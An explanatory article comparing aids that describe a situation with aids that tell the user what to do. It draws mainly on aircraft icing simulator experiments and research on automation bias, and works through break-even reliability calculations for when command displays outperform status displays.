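# Status displays and command displays in automated decision aids

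## Aids that describe and aids that instruct

An automated decision aid gives a person information or advice and leaves the action to that person. Examples include collision warnings in cockpits, software that flags tumours on X-rays and chatbots that answer medical questions. Such an aid can be designed to describe the situation or to name the action the user should take. Experiments since 1990 have compared the two approaches, at first mostly in aviation and military tasks and more recently in medicine.

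Aircraft icing is a useful first example because the right response depends on where the ice is. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the rear that keeps the aircraft level. Enough ice will make either surface stall, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. When the tailplane stalls, the nose drops without pilot input. NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* prescribes pulling back on the yoke, retracting the flaps and maintaining or reducing thrust. Pulling back is the opposite of what pilots learn to do in a wing stall, so a crew that misjudges the location of the ice may well make things worse. This mistake is easy to make because crews cannot always see the tailplane, particularly at night. Yet in a survey of regional airline pilots reported by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) in *Smart Icing Systems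 for Aircraft Icing Safety*, 93% of the 386 respondents gave visual checks as their main way of finding and diagnosing ice.

Bragg and colleagues were developing a system that would estimate the effects of ice from sensor readings and pass the result to the crew through either a status display or a command display. A status display shows what the situation is ("tailplane ice") and leaves the crew to choose a response. A command display shows which action to take ("retract the flaps"), so the crew does not have to work out the response from the diagnosis. "Command" is a rather strong word, since with either display the pilot moves the lever and is free not to. Some studies use "recommendation" instead, and the corresponding terms in the medical AI literature are descriptive and prescriptive advice.

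A command display can give the diagnosis along with the instruction, or the instruction alone. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared status and command displays in a flight simulator. According to Bragg and colleagues, the pilots with the command display were told how to respond but not where the ice was. This is the purest form of the contrast, because the instruction replaces the description. An aid that shows both the ice and the remedy is also a command display, but comparing it with a status display tests the effect of adding an instruction to a description.

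### Four stages of automation

The standard way to classify the two displays uses the four stages of work that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens said in 2000 a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The stages correspond roughly to the steps a person takes when doing the same job unaided. In a hospital, a monitor that alerts staff to abnormal symptoms automates the gathering of information. Software that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis automates the analysis. If the software also recommends a treatment, it automates the choice of action. An infusion pump that delivers the drug on its own automates the final stage.

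A status display belongs to the second stage, analysis, and a command display belongs to the third, the choice of action. The Illinois icing project used much the same scheme. Its designers planned a strip of light across the pilot's field of view to draw attention to the onset of icing, a status display to help diagnose it, a command display to help select a response, and automatic limits on the aircraft's movements to help carry out the response. They also planned a trend display, which would show how the icing developed over time and so also belongs to analysis.

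A status display requires interpretation as well as data. In October 1994, an airliner crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after ice upset its roll control. Its flight recorder logged 96 parameters, including roll attitude and the position of the ailerons, the surfaces that control roll. Investigators relied on those data to establish the cause. According to Bragg and colleagues, none of this information was available to the crew in real time. A status display would have had to do some of the investigators' analysis during the flight, turning readings into a statement about the aircraft's condition.

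A designer can automate one stage without automating the next. A doctor can take a diagnosis from a machine and choose the treatment without help. In other cases, the doctor makes the diagnosis and enters it, and the software recommends a treatment.

Stage is separate from level, which is the amount of authority the machine has within a stage. In choosing an action, a machine at a low level lists every option. At higher levels it narrows the list, recommends a single option, or carries out its choice unless the human vetoes it in time. In analysis, an aid can likewise offer several possible diagnoses or only one. For the execution stage, the icing project provides an example. *Icing Encounter Flight Simulator*, by Deters, Dimock and Selig, describes a simulated aircraft with de-icing boots, the inflatable strips that break ice off a surface. The pilot could operate the boots by hand or leave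 them in an automatic mode, in which the system decided when and how often to inflate them. The automatic mode is no longer a decision aid, because the machine takes the action. Researchers who pool experiments often combine stage and level into one ranking, called the degree of automation.

### Content and wording

"Tailplane ice" and "retract the flaps" differ in content, since one names a condition and the other an action. "You might consider retracting the flaps" names the same action as "retract the flaps" but words it more tentatively. It therefore differs from "tailplane ice" in both content and wording. If pilots behaved differently with those two messages, an experimenter could not tell which difference was responsible.

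A description can also be reworded without changing its content. "Tailplane ice" and "please note that the tailplane has ice on it" report the same condition. An instruction can also be phrased as a statement of fact, as in "the procedure for tailplane ice is to retract the flaps". Status displays can therefore use directive wording (an order), and command displays can use informative wording (a plain statement).

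Wording and content are not fully separate. "Might consider" is polite, but a reader may also take it as a sign that the system is unsure, and the system's level of confidence is part of the content. Any test of wording has to account for this, for instance by giving every group of participants the same explicit figure for the system's confidence.

Most of the older experiments varied only the content of the displays and kept both in the same terse style. They provide evidence about whether an aid should name an action, but much weaker evidence about whether it should phrase the action as an order or a suggestion. This gap matters for conversational assistants, which often mix description, instruction and hedging in one paragraph.

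### Borderline cases

A workable test is whether the output names something for the operator to do. Some common designs strain it.

A status display can work almost like a command display when a diagnosis has only one accepted treatment. A tail stall comes close to this case. For a pilot who has learned the recovery, "tail stall" conveys nearly the same information as "pull back, retract the flaps." The first message is still a status display, because the pilot has to supply the action from memory. For someone who never learned the procedure, or who has forgotten it under stress, the two messages convey very different information. The same display can therefore leave one user with a decision to make and another with hardly any, so it helps to know how well the participants in an experiment knew the link between condition and response.

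A risk score such as "This patient has a 12% risk of sepsis" looks purely descriptive because it names no action. Adding "treat above 10%" makes it a command display, because the threshold contains a judgement about the harm and benefit of treatment. In the simplest model, treatment is worthwhile on average when the risk exceeds H / (H + B), where H is the harm of treating a patient who does not need it and B is the benefit of treating one who does. A threshold of 10% therefore implies that B is nine times H. A doctor or patient who weighs the two differently should use a different threshold, even if they accept the 12% estimate. Many systems colour the score red above some value. If the label reads only "high risk", the aid is a status display by the test, but somebody has already weighed harm against benefit, and the user may not know how.

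A ranked list of possible diagnoses is a status display, while a ranked list of treatments is a command display. The treatment list has less authority than a single recommendation because the user can see the alternatives and choose one further down. How much less has to be tested, since a user in a hurry may read only the first item.

Lists of options to avoid are the most awkward of these designs, and the icing simulator contains a real one. Deters and colleagues built a protection system that calculates limits on angle of attack, pitch, roll, airspeed, throttle and flap setting as the ice gets worse. The minimum airspeed, for example, is

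V_min = √(2W / (ρ · S · C_Lmax))

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C_Lmax the maximum lift coefficient of the iced wing. Ice lowers C_Lmax and so raises the slowest safe speed. As a number on a dial, this is a fact about the aircraft. As a prohibition ("do not fly slower than this") it concerns the pilot's actions and belongs with command displays, though at a low level of authority, because it rules out some choices and leaves the rest open.

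The throttle limit leaves the pilot fewer choices. The system projects the airspeed ten seconds ahead, and if the projection falls below the minimum, it sets the lowest permitted throttle at 10% more than the pilot is currently using. The pilot can respect that limit only by adding power, so it is in effect an instruction. Once the pilot has broken a limit, the system instead recommends a procedure, such as pitching down and throttling up. A list of prohibitions is therefore more like a command when fewer acceptable options remain, and the number of options can change from moment to moment.

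### Reliability, baselines and automation bias

The case for either kind of display depends on the aid's reliability, which is the share of its outputs that are correct. In the icing simulator, reliability was 70%, so a pilot could expect about three messages in ten to be wrong but would not know which ones. More generally, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) write in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that operators who know only an aid's overall reliability have trouble deciding, case by case, whether to follow its advice.

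To find out whether an aid helps, researchers also need a baseline, which is how well comparable people do the same task without the aid. Without a baseline, an experiment can show that people do better with a status display than with a command display, but not whether they would do better with no aid than with either.

People with an aid can do worse than the baseline because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person takes a wrong action because the aid advised it, either without checking other sources or despite what they show.

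Skitka measured both with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended the response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

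On the six events that the aid missed, students who had it overlooked 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On the six with a wrong instruction, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average, though the correct reading was on the screen in front of them. Only one student made no commission errors at all. Nor did the students think especially highly of the aid. Skitka puts its reliability at 94% for announcing events and 94% for its instructions, and they guessed about 82% for each. (Counting both kinds of failure together, it was right on 88 events in 100.)

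The aid still helped overall on this task. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about eleven more right on the 88 events where the aid was correct and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. Comparisons between status and command displays therefore need separate results for correct and incorrect advice, since the totals alone would have hidden the bias here and the events with wrong advice would, on their own, have made the aid look harmful.

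Skitka's aid both announced events and recommended responses, so her experiment cannot show how much of the bias came from the description and how much from the instruction. Her definition of a commission error covers warnings as well as directives, so a pilot who retracts the flaps after reading a false "tailplane ice" warning commits one, as does a pilot who follows a false "retract the flaps" directive.

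## Why an instruction should save time and cost more when it is wrong

A command display should produce faster responses because the crew no longer has to work out what to do once the problem is diagnosed, and it should save more time when that step is harder. It may save very little for a crew that practised the recovery last week, but a lot for one that last studied it in a classroom years ago and is also dealing with a late runway change.

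Skipping a step may also do harm when the aid is wrong, and there are several accounts of how. These accounts overlap, but their predictions differ, so experiments can help to separate them.

### What the user may lose

A user who follows a command may never diagnose the problem. A pilot can retract the flaps on instruction without deciding where the ice is. If this happens often, pilots with a command display should do worse when an experimenter asks them afterwards what the problem was. They should also recover more slowly if the first action fails, because they need a diagnosis to choose the next action.

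A "cognitive forcing" measure, which makes people think before they can use advice, could test this account fairly directly. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, describes one that withholds the recommendation until the user has made an initial decision. If the missing diagnosis is why wrong commands do more harm, then asking pilots to name the location of the ice before the command appears should remove most of the extra harm. But this uses up the time the command was meant to save.

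A wrong instruction may also do more harm than a wrong diagnosis because it is harder to check. A pilot can compare a diagnosis with what the aircraft is doing. A message reading "wing ice" looks suspicious if the nose has just dropped without any input, as it does in a tail stall. An instruction such as "retract the flaps" does not describe something the pilot can see or feel. To check it, the pilot has to work out which condition the aid assumed and then look for signs of that condition. People under pressure may well skip the extra step.

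Findings from other tasks make this plausible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations could reduce overreliance, meaning a person's failure to correct a wrong AI prediction, when checking the explanation was much easier than doing the task alone. This happened without forcing people to engage with the task, whereas most earlier studies had found that explanations without such forcing left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. By the same reasoning, a status display should have an advantage only where there are cues to check and time to look at them. At night, with the tail out of sight and the aircraft flying normally, a wrong diagnosis would be about as hard to catch as a wrong instruction.

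A single instruction may also narrow the user's attention to one option. *Beyond Recommendations* reports Koon's argument that reducing a complex decision to one recommendation always leaves something out, and Miller's argument that recommendations take control away from the decision maker and do not match the way people reason. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the judgement to the user.

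However, this argument applies to any single answer, including a diagnosis. "Tailplane ice" draws attention away from the wings just as "retract the flaps" draws attention away from other responses. If narrowed attention is the main problem, a list of possible conditions should do less harm than a single diagnosis when the aid is wrong, and the difference between a diagnosis and an instruction may be modest.

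In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared an evaluative aid, which gave evidence for and against each hypothesis, with an aid that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. People using the evaluative aid made more accurate decisions and relied on it less. They were also slightly more likely than people given the recommendation to under-rely, that is, to reject correct help. The result supports the idea that single answers cause problems, but it does not isolate the effect of naming an action, because the evaluative aid gave no recommendation.

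Weighing evidence also takes time and effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that users may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation, and it recommends evaluative aids for high-stakes decisions when the user has time to explore the options. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for moving away from recommendations but accepts that they may still be the best choice for decisions made at scale. A pilot close to a stall faces high stakes with very little time, so this advice does not settle which type of display the pilot should have.

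### When both displays carry the same information

The two displays may be equivalent, which is the strongest reason to doubt all of these accounts. If each diagnosis has exactly one correct response, a trained pilot can tell from the diagnosis what to do. If no two diagnoses share a response, the pilot can also infer the diagnosis from the instruction, because "retract the flaps" can only mean tailplane ice. An ideal reasoner would then draw the same conclusions from both messages, check them against the same cues and reject them equally often. If both displays use the same analysis of the same sensors, they will also be wrong on the same flights.

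Real pilots may still perform better with one display than the other, but any difference has to come from how they check and use the information, since the information itself is the same. If pilots do worse with commands because they fail to translate them back into a diagnosis, training might fix the problem, or the display could show the diagnosis next to the instruction. One-to-one tasks are also useful for experiments because they isolate differences in how people use the information. The icing simulator, where ice formed on either the wing or the tailplane, comes close to being such a task.

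Many real decisions do not have this structure. Two conditions may require the same response, in which case the command carries less information but is right more often, because confusing the two conditions does no harm. In medicine, a command is often less reliable than a diagnosis, because the right treatment can also depend on the patient's other illnesses and wishes. Suppose an aid makes the right diagnosis in 85% of cases and, when it does, picks the right treatment 90% of the time. Its reliability is 85% as a status display but only about 77% as a command display, assuming that a wrong diagnosis never leads to the right treatment by luck. A comparison that gave both displays the same reliability would make the command display look better than it is.

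A novice lacks the knowledge needed to translate between a status and a command. A correct command spares the novice a step that may go wrong. But a novice cannot work back from a wrong command to a diagnosis, and so has little chance of noticing the error. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful with command displays, and also in icing conditions unfamiliar to the pilot. Novices may therefore benefit most from correct commands while being least protected against wrong ones.

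### The break-even rule

Whether the benefit of correct commands outweighs the harm of wrong ones depends on how often the aid is right. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies expected-value reasoning to whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its criterion combines the miss and false-alarm rates of each with the prior probability of a failure and the benefits and harms of the outcomes. A similar calculation can compare a status display with a command display.

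Let r be the aid's reliability, the same for both displays. Let a_C be the share of cases in which users succeed with a correct command, and a_S the share in which they succeed with a correct status display. Let b_C and b_S be the success rates when each display is wrong. The overall success rates are then

Command: r · a_C + (1 − r) · b_C

Status: r · a_S + (1 − r) · b_S

The command display gives better results on average when the upper expression is larger, which rearranges to

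r(a_C − a_S) > (1 − r)(b_S − b_C)

The left side is the command's advantage when the aid is right, multiplied by how often that happens. The right side is its disadvantage when the aid is wrong, again multiplied by how often that happens. If both differences are positive, the two sides are equal at the break-even reliability

r* = (b_S − b_C) / [(a_C − a_S) + (b_S − b_C)]

Suppose, for illustration, that users succeed 95% of the time with a correct command and 90% with a correct status display, but 30% with a wrong command and 50% with a wrong status display. Compared with the status display, the command raises the success rate by 5 percentage points when the aid is right and lowers it by 20 when the aid is wrong. The command display is therefore better only if the aid is right more than 80% of the time (r* = 0.20 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.80). At 70% reliability, the figure in the icing simulator,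 users would succeed in 75.5% of cases with the command and 78% with the status display.

Suppose time is short, and some users with a correct status display work out the right response too late. If that lowers a_S from 0.90 to 0.80, the command's gain triples to 0.15 and r* falls to about 0.57. At 70% reliability, users now respond correctly 75.5% of the time with the command display and 71% with the status display, although neither display has become more accurate.

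For novices the break-even point could be lower still. If they often forget the procedure, a_S might be 0.60. They would also be worse at spotting a wrong diagnosis, so b_S might be only 0.35. With the command figures unchanged, r* drops to about 0.13. This supports giving novices commands rather than descriptions, though they might do far better with no aid at all than with one that is right 13% of the time.

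With the original numbers, and assuming that unaided users succeed 70% of the time, the status display improves on unaided performance once its reliability passes 50%, and the command display does so once its reliability passes about 62%. Between those two figures, the command display does harm while the status display helps. From 62% to 80% both help, but the status display helps more. The command display is the best option only above 80%.

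Under the rule, a status display is better at every reliability below 100% if a correct command has no advantage over a correct status display, because a_C − a_S is then zero and r* equals 1. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields unless the aid can be assumed to be perfectly reliable. That advice follows from the rule if correct commands and correct status displays work equally well. If correct commands work even slightly better, they produce higher average success at some reliabilities below 100%.

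Average success, however, treats all failures as equally bad. Retracting the flaps when the ice is on the wings may be much worse than responding correctly a few seconds late. Take the version with time pressure, and assume that the extra failures with a correct status display are all late responses, while the extra failures with a wrong command are all wrong actions. If a wrong action costs k times as much as a late one, the command display is better when

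0.15 · r > 0.20 · k · (1 − r)

With k = 1 the break-even reliability is 0.57, as before. It rises to 0.80 with k = 3 and to about 0.93 with k = 10. If being late is the worse outcome, as it might be close to the ground, k is below 1 and the break-even reliability falls, reaching 0.40 at k = 0.5. Two designers who agree about how pilots behave can therefore disagree about which display to install, because they differ on how bad each kind of failure is.

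This arithmetic treats the success rates a and b as fixed, which is probably wrong, because people adjust to the aid they have. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 99% of the time is likely to check it less than one who knows it is right 70% of the time. Success rates with wrong advice, measured at 70% reliability, may therefore be too high for a better aid. Designers should be careful about using the four rates measured in one experiment to choose a display for a much more reliable system.

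### Accepting right and wrong advice

The break-even rule takes the success rates as given. Signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a real signal from noise, offers a way to explain them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use it to model people who have an opinion of their own and then receive advice from an AI system. Correct advice is the signal. The hit rate, HR, is the share of correct advice that people follow when it conflicts with their own judgement. The false-alarm rate, FAR, is the share of incorrect advice that they follow in the same situation. The model assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Their accuracy is then

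π = p_H · p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI · HR

where p_H is the person's accuracy without advice and p_AI is the accuracy of the AI, which is its reliability. The term p_H · p_AI covers cases in which both are right. The middle term covers cases in which the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects the advice. The last term covers cases in which the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person accepts the advice. Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. In practice both may find the same cases hard.

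Two further quantities separate skill from habit. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, written c, measures the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. A negative value means a tendency to accept. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

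c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time and accepted the wrong advice the other 20%. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad and were inclined to reject both. Most of this advice concerned what was the case (whether a lesion was cancerous, for example), which makes it closer to a status display than to a command, so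 people can have trouble judging descriptions too.

For command displays, the model separates two effects that the word "overreliance" tends to run together. A command might make people more compliant, so that they follow more advice of both kinds. If HR and FAR rise by the same amount δ, accuracy changes by

δ(p_AI − p_H)

Extra compliance therefore helps when the aid is more accurate than the user and hurts when it is less accurate. In one dataset, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, so accepting both kinds of advice ten percentage points more often would have raised accuracy by about 3.6 points. In another, on judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, the AI was 84% accurate and people 88%, so the same change would have lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points.

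Alternatively, a command might make it harder to tell right advice from wrong, as the account based on checking predicts. Users would then follow more wrong instructions without following more right ones. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by comparing results for correct and incorrect advice separately against a baseline.

It is less clear that adding a description to an instruction would restore discrimination. Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions in which the AI explained its judgement and found no clear overall improvement in d′. This result is in tension with the 2022 finding that explanations can reduce overreliance, though that finding depended on the explanation being easy to check. A pilot can check "tailplane ice" against the movement of the nose, but a heatmap of the words that led an AI to call a review fake gives the reader much less to check.

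The model treats advice as something to accept or reject, but *Automation reliability and decision strategy* points out that people can also respond to doubtful advice by changing how they search for information. The model also assumes that the user has formed a judgement before seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same assumption explicitly, arguing that reliance is hard to define without it. The assumption is reasonable for the deepfake data, where participants judged each video before they saw the AI's estimate. It is much less reasonable for a cockpit command that appears before the pilot has worked out what is wrong. That pilot has no answer of their own to keep, so a value of p_H taken from unaided pilots would overstate the chance of resisting a wrong instruction.

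## The aircraft icing experiment and its sequel

Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays on a task involving two icing problems, where treating one makes the other worse. A pilot who acts on a wrong message about ice may therefore do more harm than one who does nothing.

### Why wing ice and tail ice call for opposite responses

In most aircraft the weight acts ahead of the wing's lift, so the two forces together tip the nose down. The tailplane balances them by pushing the tail down, like an upside-down wing (the comparison is from NASA's pilot guide). Lowering the flaps for landing increases the wing's lift and moves it further back, so the tailplane has to push harder. This brings it near the limit of the downward force it can produce, which is why tail stalls usually happen on the approach to landing.

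A surface stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. Pulling back on the yoke reduces this angle at the tailplane but increases it at the wing. Adding power helps in a wing stall, but in a tail stall the extra speed usually brings the tailplane closer to its limit. NASA warns that as the flaps retract during recovery from a tail stall, the pilot may need to ease the pull on the yoke to avoid stalling the wing.

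Pilots can feel some signs of a coming tail stall, such as lighter controls, difficulty trimming the aircraft and buffeting in the control column, but few of those surveyed by Bragg and colleagues relied on anything except their eyes. Pilots cannot see the tailplane, and they look for ice only after they begin to suspect it. The respondents described their worst encounters as sudden, with the aircraft's performance deteriorating fast. The project sent out 6,407 questionnaires and got about 6% back, so the respondents may not be typical. An autopilot can make matters worse by hiding the problem from the crew, because it compensates for the ice until it no longer can.

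### What the Smart Icing System was meant to do

The experiment was part of a University of Illinois project, funded mainly by NASA, to build a Smart Icing System. Existing sensors measured how much ice had formed, which is a poor guide to how badly the aircraft will fly. The engineers wanted software that would compare the aircraft's response to its controls with the response expected of an ice-free aircraft, and a neural network that would estimate the severity of the icing from the differences.

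Bragg and colleagues ran the network on 230 simulated flights, and its error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft at only 0.31% of sampled moments. Much of that accuracy came from an idealised model of the forces on the control surfaces' hinges. Without the hinge readings, errors above 10% were still rare, at 0.1% of moments. But these were steady, level flights with ice on both the wing and the tailplane, and the network estimated only severity. Bragg and colleagues did not test whether it could tell wing ice from tail ice, which a pilot needs to know to choose a recovery. They also found that long atmospheric waves could reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

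In the display experiment, the experimenters controlled which messages were right or wrong and set the overall reliability at 70%. The pilots did not use this network's output, so the 70% figure does not measure how accurate a finished system would have been.

### The experiment

Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The baseline group had no aid, the status group had a display showing where the ice was, and the command group had one showing how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator with a moving cabin, using an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft to the runway by radio. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and on neither in four. The simulator reproduced the buffeting of an iced aircraft, so pilots had physical evidence to check the aid against.

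The experimenters also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on. Every pilot experienced all of these variations. The aided pilots received both right and wrong messages, but each used only one type of display. The effect of wrong information is therefore measured within the same pilots, while the displays are compared between two groups of nine.

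Accurate information from either display helped pilots, while inaccurate information from either left them worse off than the baseline group. Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30.00% of cases without an aid, 18.08% with an aid that gave accurate information, and 88.89% with one that gave inaccurate information.

Unaided pilots avoided a stall 70% of the time using only what they could see and feel. Aided pilots had the same evidence when the message was wrong, but avoided a stall only 11% of the time. If pilots who disregarded a wrong message stalled as often as unaided pilots, and those who acted on it always stalled, then pilots acted on the wrong message in about 84% of cases. The share would be higher if acting on a wrong message did not always end in a stall.

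That is far above the 20% of wrong advice that people accepted in the datasets Berger and colleagues collected. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but part of the gap is probably because a pilot on approach may have no answer of their own to use instead.

### Reliability needed to beat no aid

The break-even rule from the previous section works with stalls as well as successes. At reliability r, the share of approaches ending in a stall is

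18.08 · r + 88.89 · (1 − r)

At r = 0.70 this comes to 39.3%, compared with 30% for pilots with no aid at all. So at the reliability used in the experiment, the aid did more harm than good on this measure. The two rates are equal when

r* = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) ≈ 0.83

An accurate message lowered the stall rate by about 12 percentage points, while an inaccurate one raised it by about 59, roughly five times as much.

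The 83% break-even figure is approximate, partly because it is unclear which approaches the rates include. Nine baseline pilots with 16 iced approaches each would make 144, and no whole number of stalls out of 144 gives exactly 30.00%. Fifty-four stalls out of 180 approaches does give 30.00%, which suggests that the baseline rate also counts each pilot's four approaches without ice. If none of those ended in a stall, the baseline rate in icing was 37.5%. Changing only that rate would lower the break-even reliability to about 73%, and the aid at 70% reliability would still be slightly worse than no aid.

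### How far apart the two displays can have been

These rates combine the status and command groups. Sarter and Schroeder report in their abstract that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display, but neither the abstract nor the project overview gives separate stall rates for the two groups.

The pooled figure limits how large the difference could have been. If both groups received wrong information equally often, 88.89% is the average of their two stall rates. The command group's rate was at most 100%, so the status group's rate was at least 77.8%. The table shows what the largest possible difference would mean, assuming that the two displays worked equally well when their information was correct.

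| Display | Stalls when right | Stalls when wrong | Stalls at 70% reliability | Reliability needed to beat no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, pooled | 18.1% | 88.9% | 39.3% | 83% |
| Status, widest gap | 18.1% | 77.8% | 36.0% | 80% |
| Command, widest gap | 18.1% | 100% | 42.7% | 85% |

Even under the assumption most favourable to the status display, pilots who read a false description of the ice stalled more than twice as often as pilots with no aid. Being told the wrong location was nearly as bad as being told the wrong action. On these assumptions, replacing commands with descriptions could have reduced the stall rate at 70% reliability by at most seven percentage points, and pilots would still have done worse than with no aid.

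This fits the task, where diagnoses and responses match nearly one to one, so a wrong diagnosis can quickly lead to a wrong action. The status display may have had a larger advantage on measures other than stalls, since the abstract describes the handling of the whole encounter. But the stall figures are a poor basis for treating status displays as safe.

### Small groups, frequent errors and unfamiliar ice

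Each group had nine pilots, so one unusually trusting or sceptical pilot makes up 11% of a group. Having each pilot fly 20 approaches measures individual behaviour more precisely but does not increase the number of pilots. A second experiment with another 18 aided pilots could easily find a larger or smaller difference between the displays. The effect of wrong information is much less likely to be due to which pilots happened to take part, because it is very large and appeared with both displays.

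The error rate is a more serious obstacle to applying the results elsewhere. An aid that is wrong 30% of the time would have little chance of entering service for a task like this one. At the measured rates, an aid that was right 95% of the time would reduce stalls to about 22%. Pilots might check a more reliable aid less, but wrong messages in this experiment already ended in a stall nearly 90% of the time, so the figure would rise only slightly even if every wrong message caused a stall.

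The unfamiliar icing condition, in which wrong information hurt performance more, was presumably tailplane ice, because pilots learn and practise recovering from a wing stall. A pilot who has rarely or never felt a tail stall has little basis for doubting a message that the ice is on the wing, especially as the message fits the pilot's training. When the ice is on the wing and the message wrongly indicates the tailplane, the pilot at least has a practised response that conflicts with the advice.

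This limits what better displays can do on their own. Practice in recognising tail stalls would make both kinds of wrong message easier to catch. It would also make a correct status display more useful, because the pilot would know how to respond. The experiment had no group with such practice.

### Two conclusions from one project

The journal paper and the project overview give different advice, although Sarter co-wrote both. In the journal paper, Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable, and they extend this advice to other high-risk fields such as space flight, medicine and process control. In the overview, Bragg and colleagues suggest that commands may be better when a pilot has to respond at once to an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They would use a status display when a wrong action has very severe consequences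 or when there is more time.

The two positions agree about slow, high-stakes decisions but conflict when a decision is both urgent and dangerous. The overview's own example, a stall close to the ground, is both, so it meets the overview's condition for a command display and its condition for a status display. The conflict is especially sharp in icing because the wrong recovery can deepen the stall.

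To justify commands in that situation, correct commands would have to prevent more stalls than correct status messages do. At 70% reliability, the difference would need to be about 9.5 percentage points with the widest possible gap between the displays, and less with a smaller gap. Neither publication's summary of the results reports such an advantage or a faster response time for correct commands. Commands were plausibly faster, and the overview's advice is sensible if they were, but it is based more on that expectation than on the reported data.

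Extending the journal paper's recommendation to medicine assumes that doctors use advice from a decision aid the way pilots in a shaking simulator do. That assumption is weak because doctors often have hours to decide and can order another test.

Earlier warning might also remove some of the conflict. The project's engineers wrote a fictional accident in which a commuter aircraft approaches over mountains after a late runway change, its crew distracted by a failed hydraulic pump. The de-icing boot on the tail has also failed, and the ice probe on the nose doesn't show how severe the ice at the back is. The tailplane stalls when the crew uses a steep approach with 45 degrees of flap. In the version with a Smart Icing System, the crew learns of the tail ice during the approach, in time to choose a different flap setting. A status message is enough at that point, although the same crew might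 need an instruction ten minutes later.

### Showing the aid's changing confidence

The engineers had also planned a display of the system's reliability, updated throughout the flight. McGuirl and Sarter tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for icing. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw the aid's confidence in its current assessment, which changed with conditions.

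The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work.

The stall rates from the earlier experiment show why this information can matter so much. A hypothetical aid that is right 95% of the time in half of all encounters and 45% of the time in the other half has an overall reliability of 70%. Pilots who followed it every time would stall in 39.3% of encounters, as before. If the display distinguished the two halves and pilots followed the aid only when its confidence was high, they would stall in 21.6% of the high-confidence encounters and in 30% of the others, where they would fly as if they had no aid. The average would be 25.8%, which is lower than the 30% with no aid, even though the aid's reliability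 has not changed.

The example assumes that the confidence figures are accurate and that pilots can set aside a message they have just read. Such a display would not help if the aid were confidently wrong. It also would not help if the aid's confidence hardly varied, since pilots would then learn little beyond the overall figure.

The reversals may matter as much as the first responses. A pilot who knows that the aid's confidence was only 50% has a reason to suspect the diagnosis when the first recovery fails, and in this task the alternative is obvious, because ice that is not on the wing is probably on the tailplane. With six possible faults, rejecting the first diagnosis would still leave five to consider. Pilots might therefore gain less from confidence information in emergencies with more possible faults, or need a list of alternatives alongside it.

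McGuirl and Sarter compared two aided groups, so their result does not show whether pilots with updated confidence would have done better than pilots with no aid. The result may also not extend to other tasks. A later paper, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that people used automation more accurately when they could see its workings, but that adding confidence information did not help. Low confidence should in theory prompt people to check the advice more carefully, but the paper notes that people are prone to biases in handling probabilities and that these biases vary with the task.

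### NASA's test of icing cues

Airlines never adopted the Smart Icing System. The University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Smart Ice Management System* attributes this to the cost of installing it and the lack of a rule requiring it, and the project closed after its funding ran out in 2003. NASA later funded ICEPro, a system with a similar purpose, which estimated the effects of ice in real time and showed pilots the limits of safe flight.

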